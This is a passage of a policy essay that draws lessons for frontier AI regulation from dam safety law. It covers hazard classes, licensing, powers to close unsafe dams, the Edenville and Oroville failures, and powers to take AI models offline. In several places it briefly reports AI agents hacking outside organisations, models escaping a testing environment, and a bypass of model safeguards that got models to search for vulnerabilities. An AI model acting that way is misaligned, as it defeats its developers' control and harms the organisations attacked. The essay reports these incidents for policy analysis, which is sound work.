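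Suppose the owner builds a bigger spillway, which cuts the yearly chance of a breach to 1 in 100,000. The 50-year chance falls to about 0.05%, and expected deaths fall by a factor of 500, but the dam is still classified as high-hazard. If the owner had left the spillway alone and the ten people had moved away, the dam would have dropped to a lower class, even though its chance of failing over 50 years would still be 22%.

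Regulators do consider likelihood when they decide how large a flood each class of dam must withstand. In western states, a low-hazard dam typically has to pass a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any year, and a high-hazard dam the probable maximum flood. The lower standard is quite weak, because a dam has about a 39% chance of facing a larger flood within 50 years. A former head of New Jersey's dam safety division told ASCE that engineers designed many of the country's older dams for a 100-year storm.

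The probable maximum flood is the largest flood judged reasonably possible at a site, though despite its name it has no stated probability. Engineers take an estimate of the most rain that could fall there and calculate how much water would reach the reservoir. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that these rainfall estimates rest on outdated work. A spillway that meets the standard could therefore be too small for the worst storm the site might now get.

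A regulator could instead limit the probability of death directly. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, the operator must commonly keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone certain to die in a breach of the imaginary dam would face fifty times the British maximum with the old spillway, and a risk between the two limits with the new one. Some regulators also plot the number of deaths in an accident against how often such accidents may happen, which lets them require deadlier accidents to be rarer.

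Limits like these are hard to apply to AI for the same reason as the aviation ceiling, which is that risk estimates are unreliable. Hazard classification is one of the more promising parts of dam law to borrow because it doesn't need such estimates, though it does need a way to estimate who would be hurt by a failure.

### What the AI thresholds measure

The 10^26-operation threshold applies to the total computing used to develop a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the law Illinois passed in July 2026, explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for models that may pose what it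 calls systemic risk.

A dam's height is the closest equivalent to the amount of computing used to train an AI model. Models trained with more computing have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but they recommend it as a first filter because regulators can measure it easily and developers can forecast it before training starts.

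The $500 million threshold applies to the combined annual revenue of a developer and its affiliates. It spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, such as annual audits, but it doesn't measure danger. A company with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as any of its competitors'. California may still refine which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the state's choices in implementing the law.

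The laws come closer to hazard potential in their definitions of catastrophic risk. Illinois defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

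- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The threshold of more than 50 casualties is far higher than the one probable death that makes a dam high-hazard. Of the 23 fatal American dam failures that Graham lists from 1960 to 1998, only Buffalo Creek killed more than 50 people. A few others might have qualified because of injuries or property damage, but a dam law with this definition would not have covered most of the fatal failures. "Foreseeable and material" also makes the definition depend on likelihood, which FEMA deliberately keeps out of a dam's class. The definition doesn't sort models into classes either. The Illinois act leaves it to large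 developers to set the thresholds at which a model poses a catastrophic risk and to assess their own models against them.

Developers had begun classifying models by potential harm before any state required it. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, that the developer decides in advance will require stronger safeguards. Developers test for these abilities before deciding whether to release a model. They can still release a model above a threshold if its safeguards are good enough, but the model still counts as above the threshold. Similarly, FEMA doesn't let an evacuation plan lower a dam's hazard classification.

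Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for focusing on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and mostly neglecting how likely that is. They think this can make the thresholds too strict. Dam regulators deliberately ignore likelihood when they assign a class, but this precedent supports the developers less than it might seem to. Once a dam breaches, the water flows downstream without anyone having to do anything more. A model that can explain how to make a weapon causes deaths only if someone wants the weapon, has the skill to build it and gets past society's defences. Because there are many more uncertain steps between the capability and the harm, ignoring likelihood is more misleading for a model than for a dam.

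### Looking for the flood map

None of the AI thresholds shows whom a failure would affect, as a flood map does for a dam. Computing and revenue describe the model and its developer, not the harm a failure would do. The statutes define how much harm is too much but give no method for estimating how much a particular model could do. Capability thresholds identify what could go wrong, but not how many people it would affect.

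The closest AI equivalent to a flood map is a risk model, Koessler and colleagues' term for an analysis that traces the routes from a capability to the harm it might cause. The developer uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed its chosen limit. This broadly resembles a breach analysis, in which an engineer traces water from the dam to the houses. But the developer has no equivalent of the engineer's survey of the valley. It would need to know how many people might misuse the model, how capable they are and how well prepared their targets are. Koessler and colleagues consider a complete risk model extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios.

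Regulators can rank AI models roughly by capability, which is useful, but nobody can yet use that ranking to estimate how many people are at risk. This falls short of Premise 3, which was that regulators could rank models by the harm the models could do.

### Hard cases

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is too small to be a frontier model under the Illinois act, even if a company connects it to the control software of a water utility, and regardless of how much damage it could do there. Similarly, a law that covered only large dams would have missed most American dam-failure deaths between 1960 and 1998. Graham found that dams under 15 metres high, too small for the international register of large dams, caused 88% of those deaths, partly because there are so many of them. Based on his figures for the number of dams in the mid-1980s, taller dams killed somewhat more people per dam,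 so size is some indication of danger.

The national inventory includes even small dams when people live below them. An AI law could similarly cover any model that can operate critical equipment, whatever its size. Those models would be harder to identify than dams with houses below them, because a developer may not know what its customers have connected its model to.

A model that becomes more capable after release is the AI version of hazard creep. If the developer fine-tunes it, the extra computing counts towards the 10^26 threshold, and a substantially modified version needs a new public report. A deployer can also make a model more capable by giving it better tools or letting many copies work together, but neither adds to the computing total because neither requires further training. The Illinois act requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, which is more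 often than FEMA recommends reviewing a dam's class. The dam precedent also supports a separate requirement to retest old models with the tools people now give them.

It is less clear who should pay for the extra safeguards. Applied to AI, Iowa's rule would make the developer pay even when a deployer created the danger. This is easier to justify for AI than for dams, because a developer that runs its own model can refuse dangerous uses, while a dam owner can't stop neighbours from building houses. It is harder to justify for an open-weight model, whose developer no longer controls how people use it.

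The opposite problem is a very large model that people use only for harmless work, such as translating documents. The inventory lists a tall dam in an empty valley because of its size, but the dam is in the low-hazard class, so its owner has lighter duties. The Illinois act, by contrast, counts the translation model as a frontier model if it is general-purpose, even if people have only used it to translate.

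A model's current harmless use probably shouldn't put it in a lower hazard class, because that use can change quickly. A customer could give the same model a dangerous task tomorrow, whereas a new housing estate below a dam takes months to build. Even for dams, Maryland requires engineers to count houses that don't exist yet if zoning would allow them. Regulators could reasonably put a model in a lower class if its developer had removed its dangerous capabilities and tests confirmed it. A promise to use the model only for translation would be much weaker evidence.

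## Licences and the power to close an unsafe dam

Officials need the power to refuse permission to build or fill a dam, because a high hazard class doesn't stop anyone from doing either. They also need the power to act if a dam they have approved turns out to be unsafe.

Approval of the plans lets an owner start building a dam. The owner needs separate permission to fill the reservoir, which comes after engineers have checked the finished dam. Regulators have good reason to require this second step, since the Dale Dyke and Teton dams both failed while their reservoirs were filling for the first time. A federal hydropower licence lets its holder generate electricity at a site, on conditions that include safety.

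Once a dam is holding water, officials may be able to order a drawdown, which means lowering the reservoir. A breach order goes further and requires the owner to cut an opening in the dam so that it can no longer hold water. This breach is deliberate and controlled, unlike the breaches that kill people when a dam fails.

### What California and FERC can order

California's Water Code requires a dam owner to get the Department of Water Resources' approval of the plans before construction, and a certificate of approval before storing water. The department can cap the water level in the certificate, and it can revoke the certificate. If a dam becomes so dangerous that there is no time to issue a formal order, the department can lower or empty the reservoir itself and recover the cost from the owner. These powers apply whatever the owner uses the water for.

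The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own. As FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018) explains, the Federal Power Act lets the commission order a licensee to comply, fine it, stop it generating electricity or revoke its licence. Before revoking a licence, FERC must offer a hearing and find that the licensee knowingly violated a compliance order after reasonable time to obey it. According to the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report (2018), FERC rarely uses this power.

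Kelly House, a reporter for Bridge Michigan, lists draining the reservoir among FERC's other options. But FERC can order a breach only in an emergency, according to *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022), the report of an independent team that FERC hired.

California's powers therefore cover the water behind a dam, while FERC's strongest ordinary sanction is to revoke the owner's licence to generate electricity. Revocation ends the electricity business, but it also ends FERC's authority over the dam, and the reservoir can stay full.

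### Edenville's missed deadlines

The Edenville Dam in central Michigan dates from the 1920s. Its earthen embankments were more than a mile long and held back Wixom Lake, where people had built homes. FERC's rules require the dam's spillways to be able to pass the probable maximum flood, and by 1978 engineers knew that they could not. FERC nevertheless licensed the dam in October 1998. Three months later its regional engineer told the owner that the spillways were the commission's main concern, and in 2002 he set a deadline of December 2006 for enlarging them.

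Boyce Hydro took over the licence in June 2004 and said it would finish one new spillway that year. It then repeatedly asked for extensions. In 2008 the regional engineer rejected its drawings as "patently deficient", and Boyce replied that it had no money for construction and could not borrow any. By 2014 FERC was willing to accept smaller spillways as an interim measure, but Boyce missed those deadlines too. Boyce had also repaired a spillway wall without telling FERC that it was failing.

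The full upgrade would have cost $5 million to $10 million. France and colleagues accept that electricity sales from the dams could not cover this. FERC was less sympathetic, because Boyce had never asked a bank for a loan and refused to disclose its assets. It also held that a licensee must meet its safety duties whether or not the dam makes a profit. Boyce may have had other money, but even an honest owner would have struggled to finance the work from a 4.8-megawatt power plant.

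In June 2017 FERC issued a formal compliance order, and in November it ordered Boyce to stop generating electricity. A federal appeals court partly suspended the second order in February 2018. FERC revoked the licence on 10 September 2018.

Boyce had warned that revoking its licence would remove the income it needed to repair the dam and would leave the problem to Michigan. FERC answered that the state regulated more than 1,000 dams and had ample authority over this one. FERC revoked the licence without requiring any change to the dam. It generally doesn't attach new conditions to a revocation, since the licensee has already shown that it won't comply with orders. FERC later refused an emergency request to reinstate the licence temporarily (FERC 2020).

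Michigan's rules required a dam of Edenville's height and hazard class to pass only half the probable maximum flood, and FERC believed that Edenville could pass about half. The dam had plainly violated FERC's standard, but after the transfer it roughly met the state's, although no one had enlarged a spillway. According to House, state officials had little information about the dam and struggled to get more from FERC. They had only recently concluded that the dam met their standard when it failed.

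### A failure nobody had assessed

On 18 May 2020, heavy rain fell for 18 hours on saturated and partly frozen ground. Such rain is expected every 25 to 50 years, but it produced a flood expected every 100 to 200 years. Wixom Lake rose about 5.5 feet above its normal level, 3 feet higher than the previous record, set in 1929. The operators raised the spillway gates only about 7 feet because using the equipment for lifting them further could have injured workers or damaged the gates.

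At about 5:35 p.m. on 19 May, part of the eastern embankment collapsed in less than ten seconds. The water was still at least a foot below the crest. France and colleagues concluded that the cause was static liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged sand suddenly loses its strength. An earthquake had triggered a similar loss of strength in the sand at Lower San Fernando in 1971. Engineers who worked on water storage dams did not usually consider that this could happen without an earthquake.

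Edenville's builders left the sand loose instead of compacting it in layers as the specification required. Later engineers analysed the embankment's stability at only two places, neither on the eastern side. If they had analysed the section that failed, they would have found it too steep. The owner could have afforded to flatten or buttress it, as owners had already done elsewhere on the dam.

A larger spillway would almost certainly have prevented the failure in May 2020 by keeping the lake lower, but the weak embankment could still have collapsed in a bigger flood. FERC had pressed for the larger spillway for two decades, while nobody noticed that the embankment needed a cheaper and equally necessary repair. France and colleagues draw the broader lesson that physical inspections cannot find every such weakness.

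The released water overwhelmed the Sanford Dam downstream. The floods caused more than $200 million in property damage and forced more than 10,000 people to leave, but nobody died. The county's emergency manager had begun evacuations the night before because she was uneasy about what the dam's operator was telling her. Under one reading of the dam's emergency plan, she was supposed to wait until the dam failed.

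### Whether revocation made things worse

France and colleagues found that revoking the licence did not reduce the risk from the dam. According to House, they also judged that the revocation had a "net negative effect" on safety. Without the licence, Boyce lost income and could no longer release water through the powerhouse. Such releases could have kept the lake up to 0.8 feet lower, which may or may not have prevented the collapse. With hindsight, the team thought that FERC should have left the licence in place and worked on a plan with Boyce and the Four Lakes Task Force, which was preparing to buy the dams on behalf of two counties.

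Leaving the licence in place probably wouldn't have produced a new spillway in time. Boyce's last schedule had the first spillway finished in November 2020, six months after the dam failed, and that spillway would have raised capacity to only 56% of the probable maximum flood. A stronger criticism is that FERC kept granting extensions for so many years while the lake stayed full.

Michigan had the power to order the dam breached, and to breach it itself if the owner refused. But it had regulated the dam for only 20 months and had not yet worked out whether a breach was justified. France and colleagues recommend giving every dam regulator both powers and the money to use them.

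They thought that counties and residents would have fought a breach order at Edenville, but that the prospect of losing the lake might have persuaded the same people to buy the dam, or help pay for its spillway, several years earlier. This is a good argument for having the power to order a breach even if officials rarely use it. The lake raised property values and tax revenue for people who contributed nothing to the dam's upkeep, and fining Boyce gave them no reason to start contributing.

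### The lawsuits

Michigan sued Lee Mueller, who controlled Boyce Hydro. On 27 November 2023 a federal court ordered him to pay $119,825,000, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Federal Court Orders $119 Million Judgment Against Former Edenville Dam Owner, Operator* (2023). Boyce Hydro had already filed for bankruptcy and Mueller also filed, so the award is an example of a judgment against an owner who could not pay it.

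The court found that the owner knew the dam was vulnerable and had not told the state. This is in some tension with the forensic team's finding that nobody had recognised the weakness of the section that failed. The defendants didn't dispute the point, so the court never had to test it at trial.

Thousands of residents sued the state instead, arguing that its regulators had contributed to the collapse. Judge James Redford held a trial in January 2026 and dismissed the case on 23 April. *Michigan is off the hook in lawsuit over 2020 dam collapse* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he said the state had "received by default" a dam with inadequate spillways. He also cited experts who thought a lower lake probably would not have prevented the disaster. The residents' lawyer hinted at an appeal.

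The Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Court of Claims Dismisses Lawsuit Against State Over Edenville Dam Failure* (2026) adds that the judge found the private owners had always controlled the dam's operation, and that no inspection had warned the state that normal lake levels were unsafe. The attorney general's office represents the state, so its summary emphasises the findings in the state's favour.

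State legislators had meanwhile approved $200 million of public money to help restore Edenville and three other damaged dams, at least twenty times what the spillway upgrade would have cost.

### Licences to train or release a model

Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The powers in dam law have rough equivalents:

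| Power over a dam | What it controls | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of plans | Construction | A licence to train a model |
| Permission to fill | Storing water | A licence to release a model |
| Hydropower licence | Generating electricity for sale | Permission to sell access to a model |
| Drawdown or breach order | The water itself | An order to stop running a model, or to delete it |

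Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require a federal permit for advanced AI work. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed and would have full access to developers' systems and data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

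A Senate draft from September 2026 is closer to a control on release. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

The best reason to require permission before training is that a model can do damage before its developer releases it. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes uncertainty about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A licence required only at release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

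A licence also requires the developer to show that its plans are safe, so officials don't have to show that they are dangerous. At Edenville, FERC had to document years of violations before it could revoke the licence. But the same case shows that a licence achieves little if regulators grant it without that proof. FERC licensed the dam 20 years after engineers had found its spillways too small, and transferred the licence to Boyce before the problem was solved.

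The main argument against licensing training is that officials would not know what to check. An engineer can calculate from a dam's plans whether its spillway will pass a given flood. A training plan specifies the data and the amount of computing, but nobody can reliably predict from these what the finished model will be able to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are still new, and regulators lack expertise and information. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, then adding detailed rules as regulators learn more.

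They also warn that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The Edenville dam is an example of box-ticking. Its engineers concentrated on whether it could pass an extreme flood, because the rules required that, and paid too little attention to what a smaller flood might do. An AI developer that had to pass a fixed list of tests to get its licence might neglect other dangers in the same way.

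Requiring a licence to release a model is easier to defend because officials have a finished model to examine. It could still delay useful products, and large companies could absorb the cost more easily than smaller competitors. The danger of first filling a reservoir suggests requiring permission at another point, when a developer first lets a powerful model act on outside systems, even in a test. Officials would then have something to examine, and the model would have had less opportunity to cause harm.

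### Laws that can take a model off the market

The EU already has an explicit closure power. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also demand information about a model, evaluate it and require the provider to reduce its risks. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

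Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes withdrawing a model from the market as the most extreme measure available when a provider breaks the rules or its model poses a serious systemic risk. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph doubts that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that would do this work, has enough staff.

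The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the act is fully enforced, including by removing models from the market if necessary.

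The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its government took two models offline through export controls. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, traces the order to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards to make them search software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competitors' models had it too.

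The legal basis was unusual for shutting down a commercial service. The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technologies, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce often sends such private letters to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

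Formally, the letter required an export licence rather than banning the models. Both models were still offline on 20 June while Anthropic negotiated, according to a Digital Applied guide (2026). The episode shows that the US government can shut down a hosted model quickly, but export law is a poor substitute for a power to close unsafe models because it concerns who gets the technology, not whether it is safe.

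California's SB 53 relies on civil penalties and gives no official the power to order a model offline. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill followed a hack by an OpenAI model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

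### Draining a reservoir and switching off a model

A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, is easier to shut down than a dam. Engineers usually drain a reservoir gradually, partly because a sudden drop can make the wet slope of an earthen dam slide. By contrast, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it had disabled both models. A developer can also restore a model quickly if the danger proves exaggerated, whereas restoring a breached dam means rebuilding it.

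Because a shutdown is reversible, officials can justify a temporary one on weaker evidence than a breach order would need. They should still have to explain their reasons promptly. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. FERC, by contrast, gave Boyce years of warnings and offered a hearing. A sensible law would allow an immediate shutdown in an emergency and then require a quick review.

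Both kinds of closure also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Before FERC revoked Edenville's licence, lakeside associations asked it to wait, with support from a congressman, two county boards and Michigan's attorney general. A widely used model would have many more defenders. Anthropic's customers could at least switch to its other models, which the order didn't affect, whereas Wixom Lake's residents had no substitute for the lake. Still, a hospital or utility that has built its systems around one model can't safely replace it in an evening. If governments want a closure power they can use, they should require essential services to keep a tested fallback.

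The order's scope also matters. FERC stopped Edenville's generators but left the lake behind the dam. Similarly, if a government only bans sales of a model, the developer can keep running it internally, where it may still be able to reach outside systems. An order to stop running the model would prevent this if it covered testing and use by the developer's own staff. Neither order would apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded. Officials can therefore have a model withdrawn, as premise 3 supposes, but its use stops only if the developer controls every copy and the order covers internal use.

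## Mandatory engineering inspection of dams

A power to close unsafe dams is useful only if officials know which dams are unsafe, and they mostly depend on engineers to find out. Dam laws differ in how closely engineers must inspect a dam, who hires them and what happens when the owner disagrees with them.

### What an inspection involves

The most detailed American procedure covers the hydropower dams that FERC licenses. Its rules are called Part 12D, after their place in the federal regulations. *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022), in the government's online edition of those regulations (the eCFR), sets out each step.

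At least 180 days before the engineers visit a dam, its owner sends FERC an inspection plan that names them and describes their experience. The engineers then read earlier safety reports and learn how the dam was designed, built and operated. At least 30 days before the visit, the owner files their preliminary report. If the report shows that they aren't ready, FERC can postpone the visit without giving the owner more time to finish.

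The engineers walk over the dam, through its internal galleries and along its spillways. They look for cracks, leaks, erosion, settlement and movement. They also check the generating equipment, because a turbine that stops can no longer pass water downstream. Owners had asked FERC to exempt this equipment, but FERC refused for that reason in *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022).

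The engineers compare what they see with readings from instruments. Piezometers measure water pressure inside or under the dam, survey markers show whether it has moved, and drains show how much water is seeping through. The trend usually matters more than any single reading. If a drain's flow rises while the reservoir's level stays the same, water may be seeping through a new path, and if the water turns cloudy, it may be carrying soil away. The engineers also check whether more people now live in the area that a breach would flood and whether the emergency plan would work.

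Every ten years they must also analyse the dam's potential failure modes, which are the specific chains of events by which it could fail. In a concrete spillway, for example, fast water might enter cracks in the slab and build up pressure underneath until a section lifts. The flow could then erode the exposed ground, and the erosion could work its way uphill until the gates collapse and the reservoir escapes. The team considers the evidence for and against each step. Writing out the chain helps because a crack that looks minor on its own may be the first step in a serious failure. FERC tried the method in 2002 and made it compulsory in 2003, and dam owners have since carried out more than a thousand of these analyses.

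The final report recommends repairs and a reasonable time for each. It must record any disagreement between the consultants, and each consultant responsible for the report must sign it and declare that its conclusions are independent of the owner. The owner then has 60 days to send FERC a plan and schedule. The owner may propose a different repair or none, but must justify this in detail. FERC approves or changes the plan, and the owner reports on progress every year until the work is done. The rule sets no fixed deadline for finishing repairs, so their timing depends largely on how firmly FERC holds owners to their schedules. If the engineers find something urgent, they must tell the owner immediately, and the owner must tell FERC.

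### Who hires the engineer

| Design | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who decides if the owner objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectors | The state agency | The state, often with help from owners' fees and federal grants | The agency, subject to the courts |
| FERC's independent consultants | The owner, with FERC's approval | The owner | FERC |
| British panel engineers | The owner, from a government list | The owner | An independent referee |

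In the simplest design, the inspector works for the state, so the owner can't pick a lenient one or threaten to switch to another. The weakness of this design is a lack of money. In the mid-2010s, state programmes had roughly one full-time employee for every 200 dams they regulated, which is about one working day per dam per year, including travel and paperwork. FEMA awarded states and territories only $18.8 million for dam safety in fiscal 2026 (International Water Power, *FEMA awards $18.8m for US dam safety*, 2026). Even if states spent all of it on inspecting the 13,421 high-hazard dams they regulate, it would come to about $1,400 a dam.

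FERC has its own inspectors, but since 1965 it and its predecessor have also required owners to hire an independent consultant to inspect their dams, normally every five years. The consultant must be a licensed engineer with at least ten years' experience with dams, and can't have worked for the owner in the previous two years. FERC can reject a consultant for good cause, for example because it rejected one of that person's reports in the past five years.

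FERC says these independence rules deal mainly with engineers reviewing their own work, and it intends to apply the restriction on the owner's former agents narrowly. The rules do less about consultants who want the owner to hire them again, and they don't require owners to change consultants between inspections. Stricter rules would shrink the pool of eligible consultants, and owners already complain that there are few qualified people. FERC responds that junior engineers can gain experience as supporting members of a consultant's team.

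In Britain, a government minister appoints engineers to specialist panels, and reservoir owners must hire from these panels, according to *Reservoirs and HSW act* by HSE, the workplace safety regulator. A supervising engineer monitors the reservoir continuously. An inspecting engineer, who must be independent, examines it in detail at least every ten years. An inspecting engineer also certifies that the owner has carried out the recommended safety measures, according to the government guidance *Reservoirs: how to manage your large raised reservoir*.

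The supervising engineer's role originated in a 1966 review by the Institution of Civil Engineers, according to *The Changing Role of the Supervising Engineer* (2024). The review called for a named engineer to oversee each reservoir and alert the inspecting engineer if its behaviour changed. This supervision covers the gap between ten-yearly inspections, since a leak can become dangerous in much less time.

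The *Reservoirs Act 1975*, as first passed, lets a British owner who objects to a safety recommendation appeal to a referee, who must also be an independent qualified civil engineer. This keeps technical disputes among engineers. In the United States, FERC's own staff decide whether an owner may ignore a consultant's advice, so they need to know enough engineering to judge it. The British system has a problem with the supply of engineers, though. In 2025 the Environment Agency, which regulates English reservoirs, was working on how owners of a single reservoir could get access to panel engineers.

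The government's list of engineers makes it harder for a British dam owner to hire someone incompetent, but the owner still chooses from the list and can look for an engineer known for lenient inspections. State inspectors avoid this problem, though they may miss as much as a lenient engineer if they are overworked.

### What inspectors found

Inspectors find many problems in dams that nobody has checked before. California's engineers judged only a third of the state's dams satisfactory in their first round of inspections after the St. Francis Dam failed. The federal inspections that President Carter ordered in December 1977 covered far more dams and had a similar result.

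The Army Corps of Engineers expected those inspections to take about four years and cost roughly $70 million, or nearly $8,000 per dam. By the end of 1981 it had inspected about 8,800 non-federal dams, nearly all of them high-hazard. It judged about 2,900 of them, or a third, unsafe. The main fault in around four-fifths of the unsafe dams was a spillway too small for the flood the Corps thought the dam should withstand.

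An inspector can't tell that a spillway is too small by looking at it, so most of the programme's important findings came from calculations. The inspections were still fairly basic and relied on existing records and a site visit. The result also depended on the standard applied, so a dam that had met the standard of its day could fail the Corps's test without having deteriorated.

The Corps reported its findings to state governors, but it could not make owners repair their dams and had no money to repair them itself. Carter had said from the start that the programme would not fix the dams or relieve states and owners of responsibility. Some states used the findings to press owners to act. In others, owners with no money kept their unsafe dams. Besides prompting states to legislate, the programme trained many engineers who went on to careers in dam safety, and this probably did more lasting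 good than the findings.

Wales has better figures on what happens after an inspection. In March 2025, 99.3% of regulated reservoirs complied with the duty to have inspections, but only 92.1% complied with the duty to carry out safety measures, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Reservoir safety in Wales 2023-2025*. Compliance with the safety measures duty was 94.2% in 2021. If the two 2025 percentages cover the same reservoirs, more than ten times as many reservoirs were in breach of the safety measures duty as of the inspection duty.

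The figures are less encouraging in the United States, where about one in five of the state-regulated high-hazard dams with a condition rating is rated poor or unsatisfactory. Inspectors already know about these dams, and inspecting them more often would not repair them.

### Eight reports on Oroville

Few dams have had as many inspections as Oroville, the tallest in the United States. Its owner, the California Department of Water Resources, inspected it regularly, as did FERC and the state's dam regulator, a division of the same department. Independent consultants wrote eight Part 12 reports on it in nearly 45 years, and teams analysed its potential failure modes in 2004, 2009 and 2014. In 2016 the Association of State Dam Safety Officials called California's programme the country's leading one, according to the department's *DSOD Inspection Reports*. All the earlier inspections had concluded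 that the dam and its spillways were safe to operate.

The main spillway was a long concrete chute down a hillside. Its designers specified a slab 15 inches thick, with steel anchors running five feet into sound rock. But the builders left soft, weathered material under part of the steep section and set the anchors in that. Drainage pipes stuck up into the slab and cut its thickness above them to 7 inches or less. Within a month, cracks appeared in the slab along the lines of the pipes.

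When the spillway first ran, in 1969, engineers described the amount of water coming out of its drains as "mystifying". The water was getting in through cracks in the concrete. According to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), people soon saw both the cracks and the flows as normal. Inspectors repeatedly reported them without much concern, and the owner patched the concrete as routine maintenance.

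Inspectors often viewed the chute only from the deck above the gates, where they couldn't see the steep part. The team doesn't think a closer look would have helped prevent the failure, because it would have shown more of the cracking that everybody already knew about. The important evidence was in the construction records, which described the weak ground.

The consultants apparently didn't read those records closely enough. FERC appointed its own panel to find out why its programme had missed the problem. Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* that parts of the Part 12 reports merely updated earlier ones. The reports kept describing the rock under the chute as competent or excellent, although a geological map from the time of construction showed a wide, deep zone of weak rock where the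 slab later failed.

The same thing happened with the emergency spillway, a concrete weir above a bare hillside. In the early 2000s, outside groups questioned whether the hillside would erode. The department replied in a 2005 memorandum that the bedrock would not erode, but attached drilling records from the weir that suggested it could. As far as the forensic team could tell, FERC didn't notice the contradiction. A 2009 department study assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of soil would wash away, although a table in the same study listed soil and weathered rock up to 36.5 feet deep.

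The 2014 analysis of potential failure modes came closest to preventing the incident. The engineers essentially identified how the chute would fail three years later. They ruled it out because they believed the rock would resist erosion, and because they were looking for failures that would release the reservoir. They may have been right that a broken chute wouldn't release it. But the broken chute led operators to hold back water, and the lake rose 1.6 feet over the emergency weir. Officials ordered the evacuation when the hillside began to wash away towards the weir.

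The forensic team concluded that physical inspections are necessary but not sufficient, and that more of them would probably not have uncovered the problem at Oroville. It recommended periodic comprehensive reviews, in which people who don't rely on earlier reviewers' conclusions re-examine a dam's design, construction, analyses and operation. It also noted that most state programmes still focused on what inspectors could see. Colorado and New Mexico were among the few that had begun to add file reviews and analyses of failure modes.

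Hendron and colleagues put somewhat more weight on measurement. They think erosion continued slowly under the slab for decades, and that systematic records of the drains' flow and cloudiness might have led someone to install instruments there. They admit that the flows were hard to monitor and that their link to a failure would have been hard to see. They also found that the owner had abandoned faulty pressure meters under the spillway gates in 2003 instead of replacing them.

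Both groups already knew where the slab had broken. A reviewer in 2010 would have had thousands of pages to read about a huge site and no reason to start with that stretch of the chute. Hendron and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they complain that a single report covered the whole complex, which had too many features for anyone to check properly. A thorough review seems more likely to have found the weak rock than to have persuaded the department to rebuild the chute before it failed.

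### The rule FERC wrote after Oroville

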